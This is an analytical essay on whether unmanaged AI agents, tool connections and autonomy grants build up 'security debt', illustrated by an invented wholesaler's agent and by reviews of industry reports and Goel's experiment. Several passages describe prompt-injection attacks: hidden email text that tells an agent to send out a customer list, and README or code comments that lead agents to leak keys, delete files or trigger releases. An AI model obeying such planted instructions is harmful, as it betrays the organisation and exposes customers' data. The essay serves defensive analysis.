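# Security debt in agent deployments: do unmanaged AI agents, connections and autonomy compound an organisation's risk?

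## What technical debt, security debt and an AI agent are

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, without a person approving every step. A chatbot may draft a letter and leave a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent may look up the customer, write the letter and send it. Organisations now connect agents to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, often faster than anyone reviews the connections. Some security firms and professional bodies describe what builds up as a debt that the organisation takes on to move faster, and that grows until someone addresses it. Whether that description is right depends on what an agent consists of and what people mean by "debt".

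### The parts of an agent

In this invented example, a kitchen equipment wholesaler sets up an agent in January to write its weekly sales report. Every Monday the agent queries the customer database, which holds names, addresses, orders and credit terms, and writes two pages for the sales manager. A language model receives the request and whatever data comes back, and picks the next step. The model acts through tools, which are functions it can call, and in January it has only one, a database query. The tool relies on a tool connection, a standing link that lets an agent read from or act on another system. The agent also has a memory, a file of notes that carries over from week to week and records, for instance, that the manager wants returns left out of the totals.

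The database identifies its users by account, so the firm gives the agent an identity, an account called "sales-report". Security staff call any account, key or token that software uses a non-human identity. The credential is the secret that proves the identity, here a long key that the agent sends with each query. The account's permissions determine what the database will return, and the approval rule sets out which actions a person must approve first. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes much the same parts. The agencies single out permissions, which they say directly determine how much risk an agent can introduce.

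The report is a success, and over the year the firm extends the agent.

| Month | What the firm adds | What the agent can do from then on |
|---|---|---|
| January | Read access to the customer database | Query any customer record and write the report |
| March | The sales team's shared mailbox | Read incoming mail, and draft messages that the sales manager checks and sends |
| June | Web search | Read pages that anyone may have published |
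| September | The right to send without approval | Email anybody, inside the firm or outside it, with no one looking first |

The additions up to June are tool connections. The September addition is an autonomy grant, a decision to let an agent take a class of actions without a person approving each one. The agent's reach grows during the year, although its model and code stay the same. Reach means everything that the agent, or someone who has taken it over, could read, change or trigger. If the sales manager then leaves in October and the agent gets no new owner, it becomes an unmanaged agent, meaning one that is missing from the organisation's inventory or lacks a named owner or an access review.

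### How the sales-report agent can go wrong

Least privilege is the rule that an identity gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The firm broke this rule on the first day by giving the agent a key to every customer record, including credit terms, when the report needs only last week's order totals. The administrator chose the broad permission because it took five minutes to set up, and a narrow one would have taken an afternoon. The key also works all week, though the agent runs on Mondays. Permission that stays in force even when nothing is using it is called standing access, and a thief can use it as easily as the agent can. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn in particular about keys that never change or that several agents share. They also warn about systems that check permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can keep exploiting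 an approval that is no longer valid.

From March the agent has a different kind of problem, prompt injection, in which an agent treats text placed in material it reads as an instruction. Anyone can write to the shared mailbox, and in April an outsider sends a message containing an instruction, in white type on a white background, to attach the full customer list to the next report and copy it to an outside address. The sales manager would never see that line, but the model receives it as text alongside the manager's real request and may act on it. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the everyday example of a CV with a hidden instruction for a screening system to approve the candidate.

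Until September the damage would probably stop at a strange draft, which the manager would delete. Afterwards the message goes out.

The outsider in this story has no right to read the customer database, so he gets the agent, which has that right, to use it for him. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights induces to use its greater rights. The term is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to that file, and the compiler, which had permission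 to write there, overwrote the billing data.

According to Hardy, the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong on the day somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Foreseeing this would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The sales-report agent is in the same position, because nobody wrote a bad line of code in March or September.

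Hardy's remedy was to hand a program each permission together with the particular file it applies to, so that the compiler could never use its own authority to carry out a user's request. This works when a program keeps the user's request separate from its own tasks, which language models do not reliably do. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Filters and special training make a successful attack less likely but do not rule it out. The NCSC's advice, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, is to reduce both the risk and its impact, and to reconsider using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The wholesaler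 can therefore limit what a hijacked agent could do, even though it cannot buy an agent that nobody can hijack.

### Where the debt metaphor comes from

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992, in a report on WyCash, a program for managing investment portfolios. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he recalls that he needed to explain to his boss why the team kept rewriting software that already worked. Releasing a program early is like borrowing money, because the team gets something sooner than it otherwise could. As the programmers learn more about the problem, the program no longer matches their understanding, and the time they lose to this mismatch whenever they change the program is the interest. They repay the loan by refactoring, which means reorganising the code to fit what they now know. Cunningham says he never meant the metaphor as a licence to write poor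 code and fix it later.

The terms "principal" and "interest" also apply to security debt. The principal is the cost of removing the weaknesses now, and the interest is the extra cost or exposure from waiting.

*Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the mechanism by which such a debt compounds. Interest takes the form of effort. The more effort a team spends working around old shortcuts, the less it has left for removing them, so the next change takes longer still. The article is just as useful on where the comparison fails. The person who takes the shortcut is often not the one who pays for it, which encourages more shortcuts. Plenty of technical debts never need repaying, and if the interest will come to less than the repair, there is no point in making the repair. Some debts also vanish when the organisation switches the system off. (With agents this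 last escape is unreliable: the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses the term "retirement debt" for agents that outlive their purpose and keep their permissions and credentials.)

The article also cites the software consultant Steve Freeman, who instead compares a shortcut to selling an unhedged call option. The seller collects a fee immediately and often loses nothing, but occasionally faces a loss with no upper limit. This seems to fit security better than a loan does. Tangled code slows a programmer a little every day, much as interest adds to a loan, whereas the wholesaler's over-broad database key does no harm until someone misuses it.

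In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues apply the metaphor to machine learning. They argue that systems which learn from data have all the usual maintenance problems and some of their own. Such a system mixes its inputs, so altering one can shift the weight of all the others, a principle they call "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also describe undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. If the wholesaler's finance department builds a second agent that reads the Monday report and adjusts credit limits, without telling the report's owners, that agent is an undeclared consumer, and an error or an injected sentence in the report can then change credit limits. Sculley and colleagues hold that hidden debt "compounds silently", but they concede that the metaphor supplies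 no strict metric to track over time, and their evidence is engineering experience at Google rather than measurement.

### Veracode's count of old flaws

Security debt, in the broad sense, means known or unknown weaknesses whose expected cost an organisation carries until it removes them. Nobody can count the unknown ones, and the most widely quoted statistics use a much narrower definition. Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing software flaws, defines security debt as known flaws that remain unresolved for more than a year after discovery.

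On this definition, Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) finds security debt in 82% of organisations, up from 74% in 2025, and in 49% of applications active for at least a year, up from 42%. Veracode (2024) had reported 71% of organisations and 42% of applications. The 2026 report also finds "critical" debt, from flaws both severe and highly exploitable, in 60% of organisations. The press release from Veracode (2026) describes this as 60% of the organisations that have any debt, which would be about 49% of all organisations, but the report's wording and charts support 60% of all organisations.

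Veracode's data come from scans of 1.6 million applications on its own platform, so they describe only software that someone chose to have tested. They count organisations with any debt, so an organisation with one old flaw counts the same as one with ten thousand. The share is likely to rise as organisations scan more of their software, and Veracode names wider testing among the causes.

Figures on how long flaws stay open are more useful for judging whether the word "debt" fits. Half of all flaws are still open after 243 days. If organisations closed flaws at a steady rate, that half-life would leave about 35% open after one year, 12% after two and under 1% after five. Veracode finds about 42%, 28% and 10%. So the longer a flaw has been open, the less likely anyone is to close it in the coming month. Two explanations would produce the same survival curve. Old flaws may get harder to fix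 as programmers leave and other code comes to depend on the faulty part, which would be interest in the proper sense. Or teams may fix the easy and the dangerous flaws early, leaving those that were difficult or harmless from the start.

The count leaves out weaknesses that matter more for agents. The sales-report agent could pass a code scan with no findings, because its weaknesses lie in a permission, a mailbox and an approval rule. Some firms have widened the definition of security debt to include weaknesses like these. *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Debt*, by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, adds excessive permissions and outdated configurations to the backlog of flaws, and says around 74% of enterprises have security debt. Its chart of key statistics credits Veracode, but 74% is the 2025 share for old code flaws alone, so the figure is out of date and doesn't cover permissions.

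### ISACA's index, and one weakness scored by it

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, published a white paper on security debt that covers access reviews, unowned systems and AI tools without oversight. The paper proposes a Security Debt Index that combines three scores: severity (the business impact of an issue), duration (how long it has gone unresolved) and velocity (how quickly new issues of the same type appear). The organisation sets its own scoring criteria and scores all three on a common scale, for example from 1 to 5.

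Suppose the wholesaler scores its over-broad database key in September. It rates severity 4 because the key opens every customer record. The key has been in place for eight months, which the wholesaler rates 3 on a scale where 5 means more than two years. It rates velocity 4 because three other departments have set up agents with equally broad keys since the summer.

ISACA's text gives no formula for combining the components, and the choice affects which problems look most urgent. If the firm adds them, the key scores 11 out of 15. A flaw discovered last week in the firm's payment page, with a severity of 5, a duration of 1 and a velocity of 5, also scores 11. If the firm multiplies instead, the key scores 48 out of 125 and the payment flaw 25, so the key looks nearly twice as urgent. But a firm that multiplies has already assumed that the components reinforce one another.

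The index makes a similar assumption about duration. If the key is left alone for two more years, its score rises whether or not it has become more dangerous. The index therefore cannot show that waiting increases risk, because the scoring already assumes it does. ISACA fairly describes the scores as "directional indicators" and not precise measurements, and the index looks serviceable for flagging neglected keys. The white paper also asserts that security debt grows slowly at first, then faster as systems become more interconnected. It draws this as a curve but offers no measurements to support the shape.

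### What would have to be true

A weakness can do more harm the longer it stays in place, even if the risk does not compound like a debt. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that someone exploits the wholesaler's key. The chance of at least one incident is then about 11% over a year and 21% over two, but only because the firm has run the same monthly risk more times. The risk compounds only if weaknesses already in place increase the monthly chance, the size of the loss or the cost of the repair.

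For the risk from the wholesaler's agent to behave like compounding debt, four conditions would have to hold. First, the mailbox added in March would have to make January's key more dangerous, over and above the risk the mailbox adds by itself. Otherwise the risks simply add up, and ten agents are about ten times as bad as one. Second, the key, if left untouched, would have to grow more dangerous or more expensive to narrow, for example because staff leave or other systems come to depend on the agent. Third, new agents and new autonomy would have to arrive faster than people can review them, or the backlog would not grow. Fourth, the firm would have to be able to repay principal, which here means that narrowing the key to last week's totals reduces the expected loss, even though the model behind it remains as open to prompt injection as before.

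## The view that every agent, connection and grant of autonomy adds to a debt

People who describe agents as a debt seldom set out conditions like these, but their arguments tend to follow the same order. An organisation gives an agent broad access because nobody can predict what it will need. It puts off narrowing that access, and other work comes to depend on the agent. By the time anyone reviews the access, it is hard to remove and has been open to misuse all along. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because each decision makes sense at the time to the person making it.

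### From a quick permission to one that nobody dares remove

A conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote, so an administrator can work out which data it needs. An agent chooses its own next step, and in January nobody at the kitchen equipment wholesaler could have said which tables it would need by June. A permission that is too narrow makes the agent fail in front of the sales manager who asked for it, while one that is too broad causes no failure for the administrator to notice.

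Organisations also tend to keep giving agents more access, because an agent that can see more can do more. *Securing agentic AI* (Leung, 2025) makes this point on behalf of Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions. Leung was a product marketing intern at Okta, presenting the work of its threat-intelligence team. Okta calls the result "identity debt". Static, shared secrets are long-lived keys that more than one user knows or stores, and the debt accumulates as they spread through a system. An agent with broad permissions and a key that seldom changes can become what Leung calls a "super admin" inside the organisation.

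Okta's analysts looked on GitHub at the manifests of third-party plugins, the files that set out how Microsoft Copilot should log in to various security products. Static keys made up 75% of the login methods, plain usernames and passwords 20%, and OAuth 2.0, which issues short-lived tokens with limited access, only 5%. Leung doesn't say how many manifests there were, and public code on GitHub may differ from what companies run. The percentages also cover only how long credentials last, and a long-lived key may give access to just one harmless table. The count is decent evidence that developers choose long-lived credentials, but the claim that permissions are too broad still rests mainly on the reasoning about administrators.

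*7 sources of AI debt and how to avoid them* (2026), an article from CIO.com, a trade site for heads of IT, attributes the failure to go back and tighten access to the pressure to turn trial projects into working products. It says this pressure will probably lead teams to cut corners and leave known improvements as "to-dos" for a later release. The article adds that good governance does not fully prevent this, because new models and new agents from software suppliers will force unplanned changes.

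Farris (2026) argues in *AI Will Accelerate Your Tech Debt* that when programming was expensive, a request for a fourth sales agent had to compete for a programmer's time and often lost. Now that code costs almost nothing to write, he says, "there's no longer a natural economic brake on deploying new stuff". The cost of review has not fallen as much. Recorded Future similarly complains that AI-written code can reach production within hours while people still do most of the reviewing by hand.

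Farris thinks that making code easier to write will not make repairs easier, because an organisation that cannot understand its own systems cannot safely let an AI tool rewrite them. He is surely right about permissions. Someone can change the wholesaler's database key with a few keystrokes, but will spend the rest of the afternoon finding out what access the report needs.

The answer to that question also changes. Suppose the finance department has built its credit-limit agent, and someone has added a table of credit terms to the Monday report for it to use. The sales report never needed access to credit terms, but the finance agent now depends on that access, so an administrator who restricts the key to order totals will break the finance agent. The administrator may not know that this second agent exists. Farris describes whole organisations in this position, with systems "too brittle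 to refactor, and too interconnected to safely improve", where fear of breaking production prevents redesign.

Proponents say this debt accrues interest. Recorded Future says that security debt becomes "more complex and expensive to resolve over time", and ISACA's *Security Debt* describes "every delay multiplying cost, complexity, and exposure". Farris adds that each small incident takes up hours that staff could have spent on repairs, so they are further behind when the next one occurs. Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report gives the most recent account of how agents add to the problem. According to the summary in Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, the report describes agents that multiply faster than organisations can list them and gather access "that's rarely revoked", some of it outlasting its original purpose.

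The argument is stronger on the difficulty of removal than on exposure. The longer an agent or connection runs, the more comes to depend on it, as with an old server. But the database key opens the same records in October as in January, so ISACA needs a further reason to say that delay multiplies the exposure.

ISACA's own figures don't fit well with the idea that organisations slow down under their debts. The white paper cites an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach in 2025 as proof that weak monitoring persists. But its table for earlier years gives 287 days in 2021, 277 in 2023 and 258 in 2024, so the time has been falling, and the table doesn't show the curve that ISACA draws. Better detection tools could have more than offset a growing debt, and the average covers every kind of breach.

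### What the holders sell

Nearly everyone who makes this argument has something to sell to a reader who accepts it. Okta sells identity management. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, and its article recommends two of its own products. Microsoft sells agents and tools for governing them, while ISACA sells training and certificates to the people who would do the auditing. CIO.com carries advertising from technology companies. Farris writes for Securosis, a research and advisory firm. He warns that buying more AI tools will not solve the problem and recommends that finance, security and platform teams sort out the foundations together, which is the kind of work advisory firms advise on.

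None of this makes the argument false, but it helps to explain why each firm finds the debt in a different place. Okta finds it in keys. Recorded Future finds it mostly in software flaws, and nearly all its evidence concerns code written by AI tools. For example, it cites an analysis of more than 100 language models in which 90% of the generated code compiled but only 55% was secure. Insecure code is a real problem, but it is different from an agent having too much access, which Recorded Future touches on only when it says that "every undocumented AI integration" adds to the backlog.

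Farris also writes about technical debt in general, which he says AI speeds up. He compares weak organisations to households living from one pay cheque to the next, and predicts that thousands of companies, perhaps millions, will suffer breaches and go out of business, but he gives no figures to support this. Leung cites a survey from Okta's 2025 *AI at Work* report, in which 91% of leaders said their organisations already used agents, while only 10% of organisations had a well-developed strategy for managing non-human identities. The article doesn't say how many leaders were surveyed or what they were asked. Even if the figures are accurate, the gap between them concerns planning, and a firm with no written strategy may have only three agents, all with well-managed permissions.

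### Thirty-one debts, reinterpreted for agents

*From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic academic treatment of the idea so far. It defines agentic technical debt as the forms of technical debt that arise, accumulate, propagate and amplify because agents act autonomously, interact and adapt. The definition therefore includes growth as an assumption rather than a result shown by measurement, much as ISACA's index does.

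The researchers started from their own earlier review of 60 studies of AI software from 2015 to 2025, rather than looking for studies of agents in use. They had found the 60 studies by searching databases and screening the results, and had drawn from them 31 types of debt, which they sorted into seven categories by root cause. For the new paper, they considered how each type would appear in a system whose agents choose their own actions, call tools and share a memory. Several of the researchers checked each answer independently, and they discussed the doubtful ones until they agreed.

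| Root-cause category | An ordinary AI debt, and how many of the 60 studies name it | Its counterpart in a system of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Data and libraries | Data debt (27) | Corrupted or incomplete shared memory |
| Model and code | Dead experimental code (11) | Legacy or unused agents and tools |
| Algorithms | Overly simplified metrics (3) | Weak evaluation of what agents do |
| Design and architecture | Configuration debt (12) | Misconfigured agent settings and tools |
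| Operations and lifecycle | Requirement debt (14) | Unclear or misaligned goals |
| Documentation and communication | Documentation debt (15) | No documentation of agent behaviour |
| Testing and quality assurance | Test debt (17) | Too little testing of how agents interact |

Several of these types appear in the wholesaler example. An agent that nobody has switched off corresponds to dead code, and the Cloud Security Alliance calls this retirement debt. The undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues described at Google become hidden dependencies between agents, such as the finance agent's dependence on the Monday report. Tukur and colleagues judge that eight of the 31 types carry over to agents more or less intact, nine take a new form, and the other 14 expand into problems of the whole system, in which an error in one agent may spread through others.

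Security is a small part of the scheme. None of the 31 types of debt is a security debt, and tool permissions, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat as central, appear as one item in a list under configuration debt. Tukur and colleagues discuss security separately. They say that weak access control, unchecked changes to shared memory and unverified tool output may all make incidents more likely, and that a compromised agent could plant false information in shared memory for other agents to act on. They include debt from inadequate security controls among the subjects that researchers have not yet explored properly.

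The method made this result almost inevitable. It matches each old debt with exactly one new one, so it leaves out any weakness peculiar to agents unless something in ordinary AI software resembles it. Prompt injection is the obvious example. It appears in the discussion of attacks, but the list of debts omits the confused-deputy problem behind it.

The paper does make one distinction that the vendors blur. A debt is the decision that somebody deferred, and the failure that may follow is a consequence. On this usage the wholesaler's over-broad key is a debt and the theft of the customer list is not. (The authors do not quite keep to it themselves: their counterpart to "defect debt" is "runtime failures", with hallucinations and misuse of tools as the examples.)

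The paper offers a classification. Tukur and colleagues write that unresolved debts "accumulate and interact in non-linear ways", but they did not measure or simulate this, and they leave tests in real systems to future work. Others have begun to plan some. *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (2026) is a registered report, a study design that researchers publish before they have results, for an empirical study of the software on which developers build agents. For now, the wholesaler can use the mapping as a list of places to look for debts, but not to work out how large any of them is or whether they are growing.

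### A loan, or an option sold without cover

The main objection to the debt metaphor is that a borrower knows the sum, the rate and the repayment dates, while the wholesaler knows none of these about its database key. The key may cause no harm for ten years, or it may lead to the loss of the customer list within days. For this reason, Freeman (2010), in *Bad code isn’t Technical Debt, it’s an unhedged Call Option*, compares a shortcut to an unhedged call option instead, an idea he credits to Chris Matts.

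A trader sells a shop the right to buy 10,000 Santas at 56 pence each, at any time until 10 December. The shop pays a fee, which the trader keeps whatever happens. If the price stays low, he makes a profit. If it rises to 72 pence and he has no Santas in stock, he must buy at 72 and sell at 56, losing £1,600 less the fee. At £5 a Santa, he would lose £44,400 less the fee. His potential loss is unlimited because the price could keep rising. Traders call such an option unhedged, or naked.

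In software, the fee is the time a programmer saves by taking a shortcut. Cleaning up the code would have wasted money if nobody ever touches it again, but the shortcut suddenly becomes very expensive if a new regulation or a large new customer forces a change. Freeman objects that the word "debt" makes this sound predictable and manageable. He points out that finance directors like debt and may even get a tax break for it.

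Large breaches tend to fit his description better than the comparison to a loan. The best-known case in ISACA's white paper is Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which in 2017 failed to install an available update for a known flaw. For months the omission did no apparent harm. Then attackers used the flaw to steal personal data on more than 140 million people, and the company faced a bill of at least $575 million. Unlike a borrower making regular payments, it had no earlier, smaller losses that might have warned its managers of the risk.

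In one respect, Freeman's comparison to an option suits security better than the untidy code he meant it for, because an attacker can choose when to exploit a weakness. An attacker will use the wholesaler's key when it is worth most, whereas a programmer's shortcut causes trouble more or less by accident, when the market changes. The hidden instruction in the shared mailbox, for example, became worth writing only in September, when the agent gained the right to send mail without approval.

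The comparison with an option is weaker on time. A reader objected under Freeman's post that "Options expire", whereas "Unpaid debt lives forever". The wholesaler's key has no expiry date, so in this respect it resembles a debt. The loss is also not quite unlimited, because the agent's reach limits what a thief can take directly, though not the lawsuits that follow. The wholesaler can address both points by issuing a key that lapses every Monday evening and by reducing the agent's reach.

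Another reader argued that options could be the better model without being the better metaphor. People probably still say "debt" because everyone is familiar with it, while most managers would need a long explanation of options before the comparison meant anything to them.

### The cost of carrying a loss that may never come

An organisation can still carry and reduce a risk without knowing when, or whether, the loss will come, as insurers do. Freeman seems to think the risk can be managed, since he compares cleaning up code to buying an option, a payment now for more freedom later. In a later interview, InfoQ's *Is Unhedged Call Options a Better Metaphor for Bad Code?* (2014), he describes a body of code as a portfolio of sold options, most of which cost little when a change to the code triggers them, while a few cost a great deal. Matts adds that the expected cost of each option depends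 on how likely the team is to change that part of the code, so a team can decide where to clean up by forecasting its coming work.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the theft of the wholesaler's full customer list would cost it £200,000, and that the chance of a theft is again 11% a year. The firm then carries an expected loss of about £22,000 a year, even in years when no theft happens. If the key gave access only to last week's order totals, a theft might cost only £5,000, and the expected loss would fall to about £550 a year. If narrowing the key takes an afternoon and costs £300, the wholesaler does not need to know the true chance of a theft, because the expected saving exceeds the cost within a year as long as that chance is above roughly 0.15%.

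Suppose the firm then adds the finance agent, and that separating the two agents and finding finance another source for credit terms would cost £30,000. The repair would now pay for itself within a year only if the annual chance of a theft were above about 15%. At 11%, the firm would need well over a year to recover the money, and a manager with an annual budget would probably leave the key alone. The key is no more dangerous than before, but the higher cost of the repair has turned an obvious job into a doubtful one. The debt view is most convincing here because it does not need the danger to grow.

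The reply has limits, because most repairs cost enough that the probabilities still matter, and nobody has good probabilities. Mondaq reports Microsoft's figures for attack activity observed over 90 days in AI workloads on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Malicious links passed through model and tool outputs made up 52% of that activity, attempts to bypass the models' safety rules 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. These are shares of the attacks Microsoft saw, with no rate per agent or count of successes, so the wholesaler cannot use them to estimate the chance that someone will misuse its key. Freeman ended his post by wishing for a way to price bad code, and four years later he told InfoQ that he knew of no tool that really did it.

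Sharing a key between agents can also raise the risk of ruin without changing the average number of hijackings. Suppose a firm has 100 agents, each with a 1% chance per month of being hijacked. If the agents are separate, the firm can expect about one incident a month, and it can staff and budget for that. If all 100 use the same key, and the 1% monthly chance applies to the theft of that key, then nothing happens in 99 months out of 100, and in the remaining month the thief gets control of every agent at once. The average is still one hijacked agent a month, but the firm may not survive the bad month, and it could learn very little about that risk from a record of quiet ones. This is a better reason to worry about shared keys than any that Leung gives, and it supports that part of Okta's definition.

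The objection therefore shows that debt is the wrong metaphor for losses, since the wholesaler's key causes no regular loss and may never cause any. The metaphor still fits repairs, because access does tend to become harder to remove as other work comes to rely on it. This difference affects what the wholesaler fixes first. If it thinks only of debt, it will start with the oldest item, perhaps a three-year-old agent that reads a public price list. Thinking of options would lead it to start with the sales-report agent's right to send mail, which is only a few weeks old but is where a single message could do the most harm.

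Not every agent, connection or grant of autonomy adds to the debt. An agent adds almost nothing if it reads a public price list with a key that expires after each run and nothing else depends on it. Proponents of the view often make narrower claims themselves. Okta writes about static, shared secrets, and Recorded Future about undocumented integrations. The additions that behave most like debts are those that leave standing access behind and that other work comes to depend on.

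## The view that agents inherit and expose older weaknesses

Much of the standing access in an ordinary firm predates its agents. Suppose that three years ago someone at the kitchen equipment wholesaler put a salary spreadsheet on the shared drive and opened the folder to all staff, meaning to restrict it again that afternoon. Nobody in the warehouse has looked at the file, because nobody there knows about it. The firm then gives its staff an assistant that searches the drive. When a warehouse worker asks it what the firm pays for overtime, the answer includes his supervisor's salary. On the rival diagnosis of agent risk, the assistant exposed a security debt that the firm had carried unnoticed for three years, and did not add to it.

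### Old permissions and faster readers

Larry English of Centric Consulting, a business and technology consultancy, says such access builds up as administrators copy one employee's permissions to the next, people change roles and keep their old access, and files shared "just for now" stay shared. He calls these shortcuts tech debt, but he dates the debt to before agents arrived. The shortcuts did limited harm while files took effort to find, and agents now find them easily. ITWeb's *Can we manage the risks posed by AI agents?* adds that people may not know how much their own accounts let them do, whereas agents soon discover it.

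Cosgrove (2026) states this view in her title, *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*. She works for Mimecast, an email security company. Her colleague Heino Gevers agrees, arguing in IT-Online's *CISOs are flying blind on AI agents* (2026) that AI "industrialises" the risks a security chief already has. The view suits Mimecast commercially. In Help Net Security's *Mimecast introduces AI agent governance and managed threat response* (2026), the company's technology chief promises the "same risk model, same controls" for agents as for people, which is easier to sell if agents are only insiders who work faster.

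In IT-Online's *Sanctioned AI agents, not hackers, leaking credentials between departments* (2026), Gevers gives the example of an employee in a hurry who pastes text containing a database key into a shared Slack channel. Another department has connected its AI assistant to the same channel, and the assistant indexes its contents. The key is now also in the second department's tool history, although nobody sent it there. Gevers doesn't name a firm where this happened, but each step is believable. Pasting a password into a chat is an old mistake, but every connected assistant may now make another copy of the password.

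ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?* cites research by the data-security vendor Cyera showing that people never use 96% of the permissions that enterprises grant. An agent that inherits its user's permissions could use them all. ITPro claims that agents do so but gives no evidence, and it seems unlikely that an agent that summarises invoices would.

"Inherit" can mean that an agent receives an existing permission, as the drive assistant did, or that a firm repeats an old habit when it sets up the agent. The sales-report agent is an example of the second, because the administrator made its database key in January and followed the firm's old habit of issuing broad keys. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for separating parts of a network, seems to mean the habit in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. Without the AI, he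 says, an agent is "the familiar problem of a new identity with broad credentials and no role". Firms plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". The two sides hardly differ on newly made keys, because proponents of the debt view explain them in much the same way.

They differ over permissions that predate the agent. Switching the agent off would show whether it created an exposure or inherited it. If the wholesaler deletes the sales-report agent and its key, that exposure disappears. If it removes the drive assistant, any employee can still open the salary spreadsheet, and so can anyone who has stolen an employee's password. The assistant has still raised the interest on this older debt, because the file was just as open before, but the chance that somebody would read it in a given month has risen from close to zero to considerable.

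### Goel's experiment with over-privileged tools

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) presents the most developed technical version of the argument. Goel, who works for Microsoft, describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the agent's authority there. Risk arises when that authority exceeds what the task needs and passes through the tools, particularly when outsiders can influence what the agent reads. Much of that authority is ambient, meaning credentials and rights that a program has merely because of where it runs. Goel sorts the risks into six categories. The comparisons in the table's last column are not his, but most are easy to find.

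| Goel's category | His example | Closest older problem |
|---|---|---|
| Capability–intent mismatch | A coding agent with a command line changes files outside the scope of its review | A service account with more rights than its job needs |
| Ambient authority leakage | An agent uses the cloud credentials in its container while handling untrusted files | Hardy's compiler and the billing file |
| Indirect secret exposure | A failed job writes keys into an error log | Passwords in log files |
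| State persistence and propagation | An agent changes a configuration file that live systems use | A bad configuration change that outlasts its author |
| Prompt injection | A comment in a code repository tells the agent to delete all files, and it does | Phishing, at a stretch |
| Composition and chaining | An agent reads a file and writes output, so whoever controls the file can cause arbitrary writes | Attacks that string together several small flaws |

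He then describes three scenarios in which no software is faulty. In the first, a coding agent has the command line it needs for its work, in a container that also holds API keys. An attacker puts suggested commands in a project's README file, and the agent runs them, which sends the keys to the attacker. In the second, an agent works in a locked-down container but is allowed to start the company's release pipeline, the automated system that tests software and puts it into service. The pipeline has production credentials that the agent lacks, so a malicious comment in a proposed code change can lead the agent to release software without proper approval. In the third, an enterprise assistant serves developers across a company using its own broad credentials. A developer who has no right to some source code can ask the assistant for it, which makes the assistant a confused deputy. Anyone who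 takes over the developer's account can do the same.

For the experiment, Goel built a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that could use five tools to read files, write files, run commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. He ran each of four tests ten times without protection and ten times with one simple safeguard, for a total of 80 runs. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for instance by reading a secret or using a privileged tool when it didn't need to.

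| Test | Safeguard | Unsafe runs, without → with | Completed tasks, without → with | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tools than the task needs | A list of allowed tools | 4 → 0 | 7 → 6 | +36 seconds |
| Injected instructions in files | A content filter | 9 → 5 | 10 → 10 | +3,219 seconds |
| Secrets in the agent's environment | Removing the secrets | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 | +23 seconds |
| Pipeline scripts that send secrets out | A policy check | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 | −208 seconds |

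The filter against prompt injection was by far the slowest safeguard, because of retries around the filtered text, and half the runs were still unsafe. But ten runs is a small sample. If the filter had no effect, a gap as wide as nine unsafe runs against five would turn up about one time in seven. Even ten clean runs are compatible with a true rate of one unsafe run in four. The results for secrets and pipelines are too lopsided to be chance, but the result for secrets is hardly surprising, since an agent cannot leak a key that is no longer in its environment. Goel says his rates apply only to this set-up, with one model and synthetic tasks. He leaves real deployments, where legitimate work needs broader authority, to later research.

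He concludes that many of the risks come from over-privileged tools and ambient authority, with no new vulnerability involved. His experiment gives this some support, but the conclusion also rests partly on his premises. His threat model assumes that the infrastructure works as designed, names over-privileged tools as the source of the risk, and excludes software flaws and new attack techniques. The study therefore could not have found that new vulnerabilities matter more, though it does show how much can go wrong without them.

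Goel finds no remedy that covers everything and recommends combinations, such as isolating the agent and restricting its tools. One remedy that directly addresses inheritance is an on-behalf-of token, which limits an agent to the rights of the person asking. This would stop the enterprise assistant from handing out source code, but it would not have helped the wholesaler, whose drive assistant stayed within the warehouse worker's rights throughout. English argues that an agent often needs less access than the employee it supports, because it doesn't recognise that the pay spreadsheet next to the sales forecast is irrelevant to its task.

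### How long the cloud clean-up took

The early years of cloud computing may indicate how long it would take to fix agents' access problems. In *AI Agents are Recreating the Access Problems that Broke Early Cloud Security*, Sehgal writes that developers in those years created accounts, issued keys and granted permissions far broader than the task required, and that most teams then needed "months if not even years" to clean up. Sehgal, who runs P0Security, a seller of access controls, expects the same to happen with agents.

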